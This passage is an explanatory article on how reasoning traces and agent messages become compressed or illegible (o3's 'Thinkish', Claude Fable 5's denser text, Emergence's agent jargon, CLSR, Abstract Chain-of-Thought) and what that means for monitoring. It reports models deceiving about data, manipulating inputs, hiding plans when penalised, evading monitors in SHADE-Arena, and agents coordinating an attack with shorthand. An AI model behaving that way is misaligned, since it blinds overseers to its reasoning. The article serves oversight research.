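These methods do worse in other tests. Training with R1-Compress lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.7% to 43.3% and made its output slightly longer. At its strongest fixed setting, Extra-CoT halved the length of a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning traces on MATH-500 but lowered its accuracy by 11 points.

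TokenSkip has the most independent tests, though all come from researchers promoting a rival method. Tang and colleagues used it to cut the 1.7-billion-parameter model's traces to 39% of their length, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 64.2% to 23.4%. In *SynLat*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed about two thirds of the tokens from a 14-billion-parameter model's traces and found a smaller loss, from 79.9% to 67.1% across five benchmarks. This fits Xia and colleagues' own finding that larger models tolerate pruning better. In Wang and colleagues' test, a model trained on TokenSkip's fragments used more tokens than one trained on full traces, 4,236 against 3,781. They suspect that the fragments' broken grammar is too different from the language that models normally use.

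### What stock phrases do for the model and the monitor

A supertoken keeps the words of a stock phrase but removes some of the forward passes used to generate them. With the old vocabulary, a model can write "Wait" and run another pass before choosing between "no" and "if". With "Wait, no" and "Wait, if" as single tokens, it has to choose in one pass. Losing the extra passes should matter least where the first words make the rest of the phrase predictable, as in the longest phrases. The accuracy results rule out a large general loss on these benchmarks, but most are too noisy to rule out a small one.

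Deleting a whole phrase might do more damage, because "Wait" can start a correction. Wang and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" in the traces used for training, and compared the counts with the trained models' accuracy on MATH-500:

| Training traces | Such words per trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.68 | 88.0% |
| R1-Compress | 14.59 | 84.8% |
| CoT-Valve, which blends a model that writes short traces with one that writes long ones | 8.36 | 77.4% |
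| C3oT, which summarises the whole trace at once | 0.15 | 65.8% |

They conclude that a model needs these moments of reflection, and their rewriting instructions are to keep every one, including steps that contain mistakes. The figures can't isolate the effect of the words, because the methods also remove other things. When Wang and colleagues summarised 3,620 traces with C3oT, only 442 of the summaries still gave the original answer.

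Extra-CoT is evidence against their conclusion. It instructs GPT-4o, which labels the training data, to remove first-person narration, hedges, dead ends and repetition. Trained on such traces alone, the small Qwen model scored 47.8% on MATH-500 at the shortest setting. After reinforcement learning, it scored 64.8%, slightly above the original model, using about as many tokens as before the reinforcement learning. So a model can apparently learn to do without most of its visible hesitation, at least on problems it can solve in a few hundred tokens.

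A monitor may still need phrases that the model can omit. Zhao and colleagues sorted their supertokens into moves such as doubting, checking and changing plan, and compared correct traces with incorrect ones. Going from rereading the problem to a new strategy was three times as common in correct traces, while going from rereading to doubt was about twice as common in incorrect ones. They present this as a description and haven't tested whether it can predict errors in new traces. Hard problems could produce both the doubt and the errors. A text search would find the same phrases without supertokens, but not after a method like Extra-CoT has removed them.

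First-person narration is also where a model is likely to admit what it is doing. In the pen shop example, the model revealed its motive in the line "Manager expects 100, go with that". A labeller following Extra-CoT's instructions would probably discard that line as commentary and keep the arithmetic. The model would then learn from examples that include the sums but not the motive. The developer wouldn't see the loss in accuracy scores, since the answer doesn't depend on that line. Tang and colleagues asked five experts to judge compressed traces, and at the strongest compression the experts preferred Extra-CoT's traces to those from TokenSkip's classifier 98.8% of the time. But the experts were comparing two shortened versions, so their preference can't show what both had lost.

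## Shorthand nobody designed: o3, Claude Fable 5 and agents in groups

ORION's models learned Mentalese but went back to English once reinforcement learning rewarded them for correct answers. In several larger models, reasoning traces have moved the other way, from ordinary English to something clipped, mixed or strange. No developer asked for this change, but training rewarded the answers and left the wording largely unconstrained.

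### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the language reward

An early case is from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek described two reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a model that had only learned to continue text. It didn't show the model any worked reasoning first, because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning between the required tags, regardless of the words between them.

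R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. The traces also became hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model's training on text in several languages, especially English and Chinese.

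DeepSeek made two changes for the next model, R1. It first trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. Then it added a language-consistency reward to the reinforcement learning:

R_language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the trace)

Suppose a question is in English and the trace has 200 words, 30 of them Chinese. The language reward is the share of words in English, 170/200 = 0.85, which DeepSeek adds to the other rewards. If a correct answer earns 1 and we ignore the reward for format, a correct answer with this trace earns 1.85 in total, while a wrong answer with an all-English trace earns 1. The model still gains more from being right than from staying in English. But when all its attempts at a question are correct, they differ mainly in language, so training favours those with the largest share of English.

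DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. The reward kept the language of the traces consistent, whereas without it they mixed languages more and more as training went on. Mathematics scores were about the same with or without the reward, but coding scores were slightly lower with it. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find the result easier to read. The test directly measured how readable wording affects performance, though only for one small model and one aspect of readability.

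The reward depends only on which language each word belongs to, so a string of unrelated English words would score a perfect 1. The formula also doesn't cover symbols. A trace like "20+10=30; 30*3=90" has no words, so a developer who wanted to combine this reward with a dense notation would have to decide how to count the operators.

### What o3 wrote

OpenAI's o3 reasoned in English but became hard to read. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published some of its traces in a paper on catching models that scheme. Andresen's *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* quotes a line from a trace in which o3 decides to lie about scientific data: "We can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". DeepSeek's formula would rate that line as fully consistent English.

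People online call this style Thinkish, and they have assigned meanings to some of the words that keep coming up:

| Word in o3's traces | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|
| watchers | human overseers |
| fudge | sabotage |
| cunning | getting around constraints |
| overshadows, illusions | different things in different contexts |

The first three are close to their ordinary meanings, so a reader could learn them from a short glossary. A glossary is little help with "illusions", because the reader has to work out its meaning from the surrounding words, which may be just as odd. Andresen adds that some combinations can't be interpreted at all.

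Other traces from the same model are much clearer. In one test, researchers gave o3 the goal of minimising environmental impact, while the user asked for the lowest cost. o3 wrote "we manipulated inputs; that is a deceptive", which is ungrammatical but clearly an admission. A developer who sampled only traces like this one would overestimate how readable o3 is.

Bronson Schoen, who worked on the paper with Apollo and OpenAI, wrote in a comment below Andresen's essay that finding clear evidence of misalignment in the traces took "probably hundreds of researcher hours", including experiments to settle what ambiguous passages meant. That research project covered a limited set of tests. A company monitoring millions of traces couldn't spend anything like that much time on each suspicious one.

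Schoen cites the paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* as evidence that models seem to use unreadable passages. If so, a monitor that skips these passages may miss part of the reasoning. The words may carry information the model uses, or they may only give it extra forward passes, as the rows of dots did in the filler experiments. Deleting the passage could lower accuracy in either case, so a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that the passage holds information anyone could decode.

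### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In January 2026, Andresen described the reasoning traces of Anthropic's models as largely plain English "for now". Anthropic reported a change that June, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. These are the same model with different safeguards, so findings about the reasoning of one should mostly apply to the other.

According to the card, the model's reasoning text is "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier Claude models. Anthropic describes the writing as dense, full of jargon or telegraphic, with rare passages that are almost completely illegible. Its experts read hundreds or thousands of transcripts by hand for the wider safety assessment, but the summary of findings includes no measure of density. "Somewhat" could therefore mean anything from an occasional missing "the" or "a" to text that is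 hard to follow.

In the best-known example, Mythos works on a card puzzle near the end of training. It begins in "human understandable language that gradually becomes incomprehensible", according to the system card's caption, which the software company NashTech quotes on its blog. NashTech adds that this kind of drift happened on the hardest puzzles.

The trace became strange only as it went on. If the model had simply learned a new language, the trace should have been strange from the first line. Each odd phrase may make the next one more likely, because the model reads its own trace as it writes. If so, long traces on hard problems would be affected most, and a monitor that sampled only the opening lines would miss the problem. One extreme example can't establish this explanation, and because it comes from the training run, it is weak evidence of how often users' questions lead to such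 text.

Denser reasoning didn't make the model better at hiding its intentions. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task, Mythos 5 was generally worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, at concealing its aims from a monitor that read its reasoning. The two models were about equally able to control what their reasoning contained.

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, doesn't mention density. This doesn't show that the traces became clearer, since Anthropic may have had nothing new to add. The summary does report that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning and at completing covert tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Neither ability requires strange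 language. A model with good control over its trace could write clear English that leaves out what the monitor needs.

### Phrases that spread among agents

A reasoning trace only has to be useful to the model that writes it. Messages between agents can also become hard for people to follow, even though another model has to understand them. On 15 September 2026, the Guardian reported on an experiment in which Emergence, an AI laboratory in New York, left groups of agents to run small simulated societies.

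Emergence created eight virtual worlds and put ten agents in each. Seven worlds each used a single model, and the eighth mixed several. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, along with versions of Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, according to *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* in the Argentine newspaper La Nación. The agents had more than 120 tools and access to real news, and the weather in their worlds matched New York's. They managed resources, built tools and voted on shared decisions. The simulation ran for 16 days, though the Grok world died out on the fourth day.

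In each of the examples below, the agents came to use a phrase in a sense that nobody had given them:

| Phrase | World | Meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| the ledger remembers | Mistral | past actions are on record and will count | about 5,000 |
| cold read | Mixed | an independent check that settles a dispute | 1,472 |
| name-first | Claude | taking responsibility for a claim by putting your name to it | 1,065 |
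| clean null | GPT | the verified absence of a signal, used as evidence | 863 |
| cold hands | Claude | independent reviewers | not given |
| forge-smith | DeepSeek | an agent that builds tools for others | not given |

The counts come from La Nación. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, in *„Demuraj plus memorie orală egal un ventil”*, relays the last two meanings from the Guardian.

Some sentences combined several such phrases. A Claude agent said a paper had eaten three cold hands and come out more honest each time, which probably means that each of three independent reviews made it more accurate. A DeepSeek agent wrote that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Demurrage is a charge for leaving a shipping container too long, but the researchers couldn't explain the sentence as a whole.

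Emergence also estimated how many messages an outsider couldn't follow. La Nación's figures for this differ from those in *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, an article by the Russian outlet The Insider, which read the full report.

| World | The Insider | La Nación |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 40% | nearly 55% |
| GPT | 35% | nearly 50% |
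| Claude | 30% | over 40% |
| DeepSeek | not given | up to 20% |
| Qwen and Mistral | not given | almost always below 5% |

La Nación writes that the shares climbed to its figures, so those may be peaks, while The Insider's may be averages over the whole run. La Nación also writes that the researchers couldn't understand these messages. According to The Insider, language models scored the messages, with instructions to decide whether an observer with technical training could recover the general meaning of each one.

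This method could overestimate or underestimate what a human observer would understand. A model judge might overestimate it because models can follow text that people can't, as the BabelTele tests showed. But an observer who had followed the society from the start would know what "cold hands" meant and could read messages that baffle a newcomer. The scores are best used as a rough comparison between worlds.

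The Mistral agents repeated their most common phrase about 5,000 times, more than any other phrase in the table, yet almost all of their messages remained readable. So agents can share a lot of invented vocabulary without becoming hard to follow. "The ledger remembers" is easy to understand in context, whereas the sentence about demurrage would be difficult even for someone who knew every word.

### Was it a secret language?

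Euronews' headline, *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026), is typical of the press coverage. La Nación went further, claiming in its headline that the agents invented a language to keep humans out. The evidence for that motive is weak. According to The Insider, Emergence's own researchers note that shared jargon doesn't by itself indicate an intent to conceal. The agents also mostly used English words and grammar, so their jargon wasn't a separate language.

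SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) says most of the conclusions drawn from the experiment are wrong. But it agrees with a warning by Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, that observing agents isn't the same as understanding them. Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang and new language at King's College London, read the transcripts and compared them to *Finnegans Wake* and to professional jargon, which makes communication easier for insiders and harder for everyone else.

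Baronchelli (2026), who has studied such conventions for twenty years, finds the result familiar. His post, *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, shares its title with a paper he co-wrote in 2006. He and his colleagues have observed the same process in simple models, human groups and populations of language models. One member introduces an expression, others adopt it, and soon everyone uses it without explanation. If simple models can do this, a shared vocabulary is not evidence that anyone planned it.

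Baronchelli also discusses an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood into OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face. Those agents found a shared message board and developed shorthand and rules to coordinate their work. The shorthand helped them do something harmful, whether or not it was meant to hide anything. An investigator would have to learn it before reconstructing who had done what.

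### Why the wording drifts

The most common explanation is pressure for brevity, since shorter traces cost less. Emergence's researchers similarly suggest that agents in groups condense language to communicate more efficiently and reduce computing costs, according to bzh.life's *ШІ створює «сюрреалістичний діалект», який людям дедалі складніше розуміти*, which relays the Guardian's story.

Fable 5 fits this explanation reasonably well. Its reasoning is telegraphic, and Anthropic's launch announcement describes the model as more token-efficient than earlier Claude models. But Anthropic doesn't claim one caused the other, and a model can also save tokens by taking fewer wrong turns.

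The explanation fits R1-Zero poorly. DeepSeek didn't penalise length, and late in training it raised the output limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. The traces got longer while mixing languages freely. Chinese also doesn't necessarily save tokens. The article in the earlier comparison took more tokens in Chinese than in English, although a tokenizer made by a Chinese company may well encode Chinese in fewer tokens.

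It doesn't explain o3's vocabulary either, since repeating "disclaim" makes the text longer. Some of the agents' phrases are also longer than the plain version. The remark about the paper and the cold hands takes about a dozen words, while "three independent reviews made the paper more accurate" takes eight. "Clean null" is about three words shorter than "verified absence of a signal", but over 863 uses that saves only about 2,600 words, which is very little for ten agents talking for 16 days.

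When developers pushed models to be brief, the shorthand usually stayed readable. The small model on FriendliAI ended up using arrow notation, and zxsimon's used bare equations. Those tasks were easy, and harder ones might lead to stranger shorthand. But these experiments produced abbreviations, so pressure for brevity alone probably doesn't explain "disclaim disclaim".

Habits left over from training are a second explanation. DeepSeek used the same basic method as ORION, GRPO, which applies a trace's score to every token in it. If a correct trace includes a stray "vantage", training makes that word more likely along with the steps that solved the problem.

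Over thousands of questions, a useless word should be about as common in wrong traces as in right ones, so most of the training pushes toward and away from it should cancel out. The mechanism explains why useless words can survive, since nothing in the reward removes them, but it doesn't easily explain why they would multiply. A word might multiply if the model used it mainly on problems it was getting better at. It might also spread within a trace because the model tends to repeat what it has already written.

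Some odd text may come from how the software picks each token. DeepSeek found that sampling with more randomness led to incoherent text in the last stage of training R1, so it reduced the randomness. In its tests, always choosing the most probable token made long traces more repetitive. Neither finding is about o3, but incoherent or repetitive text can appear even when a model has not developed a new vocabulary.

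The third explanation is that the words are useful because of what they mean. This is the most convincing account for groups of agents, since an expression spreads only if other agents can use it. Nobody rewarded the agents in Emergence's worlds for inventing phrases, so the phrases must have come from the conversation itself. Reporting by bzh.life also hints at this. The agents' language sometimes stayed clear when they reasoned privately, as in an excited remark about finding a shared forum and other agents, but their messages to one another were more cryptic. Antena 3 quotes one in which an agent tells another that it is "firstflagPOISONED" and so has no points to lose.

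The forum remark probably comes from the OpenAI agents that METR investigated, because those agents also found a shared message board. Either way, the contrast suggests that jargon in messages and strange wording in traces can have different causes. A developer could read an agent's private reasoning to learn what its messages meant, as long as the reasoning stays clear.

The evidence only partly supports the idea that o3 has a private vocabulary. It uses "watchers" and "fudge" with fairly steady meanings, and a model that often has to reason about oversight and sabotage may benefit from fixed words for them, but "illusions" has no steady meaning. An experiment could separate the explanations by replacing "watchers" with "overseers" throughout a trace and letting the model continue. If the model uses the word for its meaning, it should reach much the same answer. Replacing the strange passages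 with dots, one per token, would test whether the model needs only the extra forward passes.

The cases have different causes. R1-Zero's language mixing most likely carried over from its original training, while the agents' phrases are a working vocabulary. Brevity is a plausible but untested reason for Fable 5's telegraphic style. All three may contribute to o3's shorthand.

### Making traces readable again

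R1 is the best evidence that developers can reverse the drift, because DeepSeek published what it changed and how the change affected performance. A simple reward kept the language consistent throughout training but made the model slightly worse at coding. The examples of conversational reasoning probably helped too, but the test with the 7-billion-parameter model isolates only the reward's effect, since that model had already learned from those examples. Traces still mixed languages during the second round of reinforcement learning, particularly when the questions came in several languages, so DeepSeek kept the reward there too.

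OpenAI's models are a more impressive example, but the evidence is weaker. Andresen saw an improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, after o3 had drifted furthest of all. The essay gives no scores for this improvement, and a change in the training data could have caused it by accident, without the deliberate correction Andresen suspects. Still, the models also became more capable over that period, so better reasoning evidently doesn't require stranger language.

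The comparison ends with GPT-5.2. Emergence used the later GPT-5.5, and its judges found 35% of the messages in that world opaque. The agents sending those messages had spent days together, so the result can't show whether GPT-5.5's private traces became harder to read. Anthropic's models moved in the opposite direction that year, from largely plain English in January to denser text in June. The industry has no single trend, so each new model needs to be checked separately.

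DeepSeek's reward wouldn't fix Thinkish, because the words are already English. Andresen describes a method better suited to the problem, in which a weaker model checks whether it can follow each step. A developer could reward the stronger model for passing that check. Another idea is to rewrite each step in a standard formal structure, such as "PRIMALITY_CHECK(7)" instead of a sentence about whether 7 is prime. This would impose a dense notation much like Mentalese, to remove choices of wording in which a model could hide information. Andresen warns that none of these methods has proved robust.

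One commenter suggests leaving the shorthand alone and having another copy of the model, or a model trained for the task, translate it. This would make the shorthand readable without impairing the model's reasoning. But a translator can fill gaps with plausible guesses, as one did when restoring TokenSkip's pruned traces, and a fluent but wrong translation of "customizing illusions" would look as convincing as a correct one.

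Rewarding legibility has its own risk, because it is hard in practice to judge the form of a trace, such as whether it is in English or easy to follow, without also judging its content. Andresen cites an experiment in which penalizing a model for planning something bad in its trace taught it to hide its plans while it kept misbehaving. DeepSeek judged R1's helpfulness only by the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but it judged harmlessness by the whole response, including the reasoning.

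A weaker model could rate a trace as fully legible even if a human reviewer can't understand it. Developers would need to compare the model's ratings with those of people who try to follow the same traces, and repeat the comparison as the wording changes.

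## Symbols that models invent for themselves: CLSR and Abstract Chain-of-Thought

Two systems from 2026 ask models to invent a shorthand, which o3 and Emergence's agents did without being asked. Communicative Language Symbolism Routing (CLSR) has a model write its own compact languages and keeps the ones that work. Abstract Chain-of-Thought gives a model 64 new symbols that mean nothing at first and trains it to reason with them. Neither system requires the result to be readable by people, so comparing them with notations designed for people gives some idea of what is lost by keeping a notation readable.

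### How CLSR selects its languages

In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, Pei, Huang and Wang (2026) call each invented notation a Language Symbolism Framework. It is a text of 500 to 2,000 tokens that sets out the symbols, the grammar and the rules for using them. The model reads this text before it answers a question, and its weights don't change. Copies of one model invent the notations, and each copy sees different worked examples and makes different random choices.

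The process works like selective breeding. The copies read a few dozen solved problems and propose languages, 100 by default, that should save tokens without harming the reasoning. The model then tries every language on a new group of problems, and software records whether each answer is correct and how long it is. Correct answers rank above wrong ones, with shorter correct answers ranked higher. The model then revises or combines the languages that produced the top-ranked answers, while the best languages pass unchanged into the next generation. The main tests use the fifth generation.

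A router, which is the same model with a different prompt, chooses a language for each question. It first names one or two subjects, such as algebra, and then reads a one-line summary of each language for those subjects, including the language's past accuracy and typical length. It then writes a plan. For the equation 2x + 3 = 11, the plan is `M:S;L:ALG1;R:1;K:1;A:none;S:ans`, which tells the model to use the language ALG1 once and stop when it has an answer. On harder questions, the router can have the model answer in several languages and take a vote, or chain languages together. For example, to find the acceleration of a 2-kilogram mass pulled with 10 newtons, the model writes a = F/m in a physics language and then calculates the number in an algebra language.

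### What an outsider can read

The plain-language summary of *When LLMs Develop Languages* describes the goal as languages that models can read "without caring about human readability". The published examples are nevertheless fairly easy to follow. One question asks how many ways eight people can sit around a circular table if three of them refuse to sit next to each other. Rotations of the same seating count once. The trace is on the left:

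| Trace | Likely meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cs n = 8 | people at the table | 8 |
| Cs k = 3 | people who must sit apart | 3 |
| St1 total = (n - 1)! | all circular seatings | 5,040 |
| St2 fix = (n - k - 1)! | seatings of the other five | 24 |
| St3 gap = (n - k) | gaps between those five | 5 |
| Re ways = total * fix * gap | the three numbers multiplied | 604,800 |
| An "Total ways = 1440" | the answer | 1,440 |

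Anyone who knows what a factorial is could read this trace without a glossary and see that its formula is wrong, because it gives 604,800 rather than 1,440. The correct method is to seat the other five people (24 ways) and then put the three into different gaps (5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways), which gives 24 × 60 = 1,440. The trace still ends with 1,440, so it doesn't show how the model got the right answer. The model may have remembered it or worked it out without writing the steps. The paper presents the trace as a success, since the benchmark checks only the final number.

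The definitions of the languages contain mistakes too. Pei and colleagues print three, and two of them include a worked example with a wrong answer. One example produces 36 grams of water from 34 grams of hydrogen and oxygen. The other gives the 2,020th term of a sequence as 21/100, when it is 101/525. The model reads these definitions before it answers, and no person edits them. The selection process kept the two definitions despite their errors, so the model probably learns the format from the examples, and whether they are correct probably has little effect.

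The science language also gives F two meanings in neighbouring lines of its example about force. "C: F=6" gives the force, and "F: 6" gives the final answer. A reader can work this out in a short trace, but might not in a long one.

Pei and colleagues attribute the languages' readability to the model's training, which covered the algebra, abbreviations and technical notation that the languages mostly recombine. But three published examples are too few to show that every language is this readable. Different runs also produce different languages, so a person who had learned one would have to learn the next from scratch.

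Even closely related models lose some accuracy when they use each other's languages. When Qwen3-8B used languages invented by the smaller Qwen3-4B, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 86.8% to 81.8%. When Qwen3-4B used languages invented by Qwen3-8B, the loss was only 0.6 points.

The paper warns that compact traces may be harder for people to audit, and suggests having a smaller model write a readable explanation for users. For the seating problem, that model would have to either repeat the wrong formula or replace it with a correct one that the trace never contained. The corrected explanation would look better but be less informative to an auditor.

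### How much CLSR saves

Pei and colleagues tested four models on seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. They also ran Sketch-of-Thought, the prompted shorthand with three fixed styles, on the same questions. These are averages over the seven benchmarks, calculated from the paper's results, with tokens in brackets:

| Model | Ordinary reasoning | Sketch-of-Thought | CLSR |
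|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 45.4% (684) | 43.5% (310) | 45.0% (294) |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 77.3% (2,811) | 74.8% (1,078) | 76.1% (955) |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.2% (989) | 65.5% (499) | 67.7% (445) |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.0% (1,038) | 67.7% (478) | 71.0% (394) |

According to the abstract, the method cuts token use by a factor of three to six. The reduction is at least threefold in 12 of the 28 combinations of model and benchmark, and the largest is fivefold. In the other 16, token use falls by a factor of 1.6 to 2.9. Savings were often smallest on AIME, where Qwen3-8B still used 2,361 tokens per problem.

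These token counts include the router's plan but not the language definition, which the model also has to read. A provider can store the definition and reuse it for many questions, so reading it takes little computation. Including an allowance for reading the stored definition raises CLSR's total on MATH-500 from 245 tokens to the equivalent of 283, which is still below Sketch-of-Thought's 322.

Compared with Sketch-of-Thought, CLSR is 1.3 to 3.4 points more accurate and uses 5% to 18% fewer tokens. This is the fairest available comparison between a designed shorthand and invented ones, but it doesn't isolate the effect of readability. CLSR searches for good languages for several days on eight graphics cards, and learns from hundreds of solved problems for each benchmark. Its router can also use extra rounds on hard questions. Since the invented languages are largely readable, the extra accuracy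 probably comes from the search and the extra rounds. A team could run the same search for a human-readable notation by adding a readability score to the selection.

The comparison also includes a DeepSeek model that reasons at length, a kind of model the Sketch-of-Thought paper didn't test. On MATH-500, the sketches shortened its output from 3,544 tokens to 1,982 and lowered its accuracy from 91.2% to 84.1%. CLSR reached 88.1% with 1,753 tokens. Both methods can shorten long traces considerably, but they lowered accuracy more here than on most of the easier benchmarks.

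### Reasoning with 64 new symbols

CLSR's languages draw on notation the model has already learned. Abstract Chain-of-Thought, from IBM Research, uses new symbols with no link to that notation. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) add 64 tokens, named TOKEN_A, TOKEN_B and so on, to a model's vocabulary and give each a random vector. Before answering, the model writes up to 128 of these tokens instead of a reasoning trace in English.

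The paper illustrates this with a car that drives to a town at 60 km/h, waits half an hour and returns at 80 km/h, taking four hours in all. An English trace would contain the equation d/60 + 0.5 + d/80 = 4 and the steps for solving it to get a distance of 120 km. The abstract trace is "C AE F A BB D G BA H AC B AD F", followed by the answer.

At first the model has no idea what to do with the symbols, so training begins with a warm-up in three rounds. Each round has two parts:

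| Part | What the model sees | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Question, English reasoning, symbols, answer | To write the answer without direct access to the English reasoning |
| Self-distillation | Question, symbols, answer | To produce useful symbols from the question alone |

In the bottleneck, the model can attend to the English reasoning while it processes the symbols. A mask hides the English when the model writes the answer, so the reasoning can help only through the symbols' positions. In self-distillation, the model writes its own symbols for a question without the English reasoning, then trains on them together with the correct answer.

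The next stage is reinforcement learning with the same basic method that ORION uses (GRPO), except that another model scores the responses. While the model writes a trace, the software blocks every token except the 64 symbols and the end marker. If the model gives TOKEN_F a probability of 2%, TOKEN_A 1% and ordinary words the other 97%, blocking the words raises TOKEN_F to two thirds and TOKEN_A to one third. This prevents the model from drifting back to English within the trace, which ORION's models did when reinforcement learning rewarded only their answers.

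### Results by benchmark

The main comparison is with copies of the same model that trained on English reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, with average tokens in brackets:

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained with English | Trained with symbols | Fewer tokens than English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 82.4% (1,205) | 92.6% (1,671) | 90.8% (144) | 11.6 times |
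| AlpacaEval, following instructions | 52.4% (322) | 58.4% (496) | 60.8% (225) | 2.2 times |
| HotpotQA, combining facts | 51.1 (527) | 58.1 (735) | 58.8 (171) | 4.3 times |
| GPQA-Diamond, hard science | 44.9% (767) | 51.5% (1,382) | 50.5% (174) | 7.9 times |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3% (3,981) | 25.6% (9,343) | 24.4% (3,438) | 2.7 times |

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's response to a reference, and HotpotQA measures overlap with the correct answer. The results were similar on a smaller Qwen model and an IBM Granite model. Qwen3-32B scored 94.6% on MATH-500 with 167 tokens when it reasoned in the symbols, compared with 95.0% and 1,832 tokens when it reasoned in English.

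The paper's abstract reports a best result of 11.6 times fewer "reasoning tokens", but the counts behind that figure, 1,671 and 144, include the answer as well as the trace. The larger count also comes from a model that English training had made wordier. Compared with the model before training, the method uses 8.4 times fewer tokens on MATH-500.

On AIME, the model wrote 3,438 tokens on average, but a trace can have at most 128 symbols. Unless Ramji and colleagues raised the limit for this test, more than 96% of the output was ordinary text in the answer. The symbols apparently didn't replace written working on the hardest problems, since the model still did much of it after the trace, where a person can read it.

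All the Qwen models also ran with their long-reasoning mode switched off, and their low AIME scores reflect this. In tests by Pei and colleagues, a DeepSeek version of Qwen3-8B that reasons at length scored 86.2% on earlier AIME problems. Abstract Chain-of-Thought has therefore matched moderately long English reasoning, but not the longer reasoning that solves most competition problems.

### Do the symbols carry content?

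A symbol could store a result, as "30" does in the pen shop trace, or it could merely give the model another forward pass, as the dots did in Pfau and colleagues' filler-token experiment. Dots can't store a result because every dot is the same whatever the model has computed, but a symbol chosen from 64 options can hold log₂(64) = 6 bits, enough for any whole number from 0 to 63. In principle, one symbol could stand for 30, and the next pass could multiply it by 3. The symbols could therefore support step-by-step computation that dots can't, though the model doesn't have to use them that way.

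Ramji and colleagues compared their method with pause tokens, a single filler token repeated many times. Qwen3-8B scored 78.6% on MATH-500 with pause tokens, down from 82.4% before training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the symbols, because the pause-token model also lacked the English-guided warm-up and the reinforcement learning.

The tests with different codebook sizes are more informative. With a codebook of one symbol, every trace is a row of identical tokens, much like the dots, but the training is otherwise the same. Scores on three benchmarks generally rose as the codebook grew from one symbol to 64, then levelled off or fell. If the symbols only gave the model extra forward passes, a larger choice of symbols shouldn't have helped.

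The order of the symbols also matters. Shuffling them within each trace lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%, close to the model's starting accuracy. Shuffling the lines of an English trace lowered accuracy by 11 points. These drops don't prove that the order encodes a solution, because a shuffled trace might do harm simply by being unlike anything the model has seen. The paper doesn't report a better test, which would replace each trace with one from a different question. If accuracy stayed the same, the traces couldn't contain much information about the particular problem.

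Some of the benefit may also come from the training rather than the symbols. Another baseline gradually removes the English reasoning steps during training until the model answers without them. It scored 88.6% on MATH-500 with 169 tokens, slightly better than Abstract Chain-of-Thought after the warm-up alone, which scored 88.0% with 173 tokens. Abstract Chain-of-Thought did better than this baseline only after reinforcement learning, which the baseline never received.

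Even if the symbols carry content, a reader who knew what all 64 meant could still miss part of the reasoning. In the first round of warm-up, the software picks the symbols at random, so they can't encode anything about the problem. The model instead gets help writing the answer from its internal vectors at those positions, which it computed while it could see the English reasoning. In later rounds the model chooses its own symbols, but the answer still draws on the vectors.

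### Why a power law isn't a dictionary

Ramji and colleagues found that the model uses a few symbols constantly and most of them rarely. After reinforcement learning, it used TOKEN_F far more often than any other symbol. The distribution resembles Zipf's law, under which the second most common word in a language appears about half as often as the most common one, and the third about a third as often. The researchers take this as a sign that the model has learned "meaningful concepts".

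Frequencies alone can't show this. Shuffling every trace would leave them unchanged, yet it removes most of the gain from training. Random typing on a keyboard with a space bar can also produce a similar curve, with a few very common "words" and many rare ones, even though the words have no meaning.

The paper's control experiment also supports this. When the model was trained with reinforcement learning but no warm-up, it also used one token, TOKEN_T, the most and hardly used some of the others. The distribution was less like a power law but still clearly uneven, even though this model scored slightly below the untrained one on MATH-500.

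A true power law would not show what the tokens mean either. TOKEN_F might mean "the", stand for multiplication, or be padding. To find out, researchers would have to find the problems where it appears, guess its meaning, and check whether replacing it changes the answer in the way that meaning implies. They would also need to test whether it means the same thing in different contexts, since o3's "illusions" did not.

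### What the authors say about oversight

*Thinking Without Words* describes the symbols as a possible new interface for monitoring. In a later, more cautious post, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo write that they don't yet have a way to monitor the symbols in terms people can understand. Researchers can examine each symbol's vector in isolation, but it is hard to work out what a symbol does in context. The three consider that understanding necessary for a proper safety assessment.

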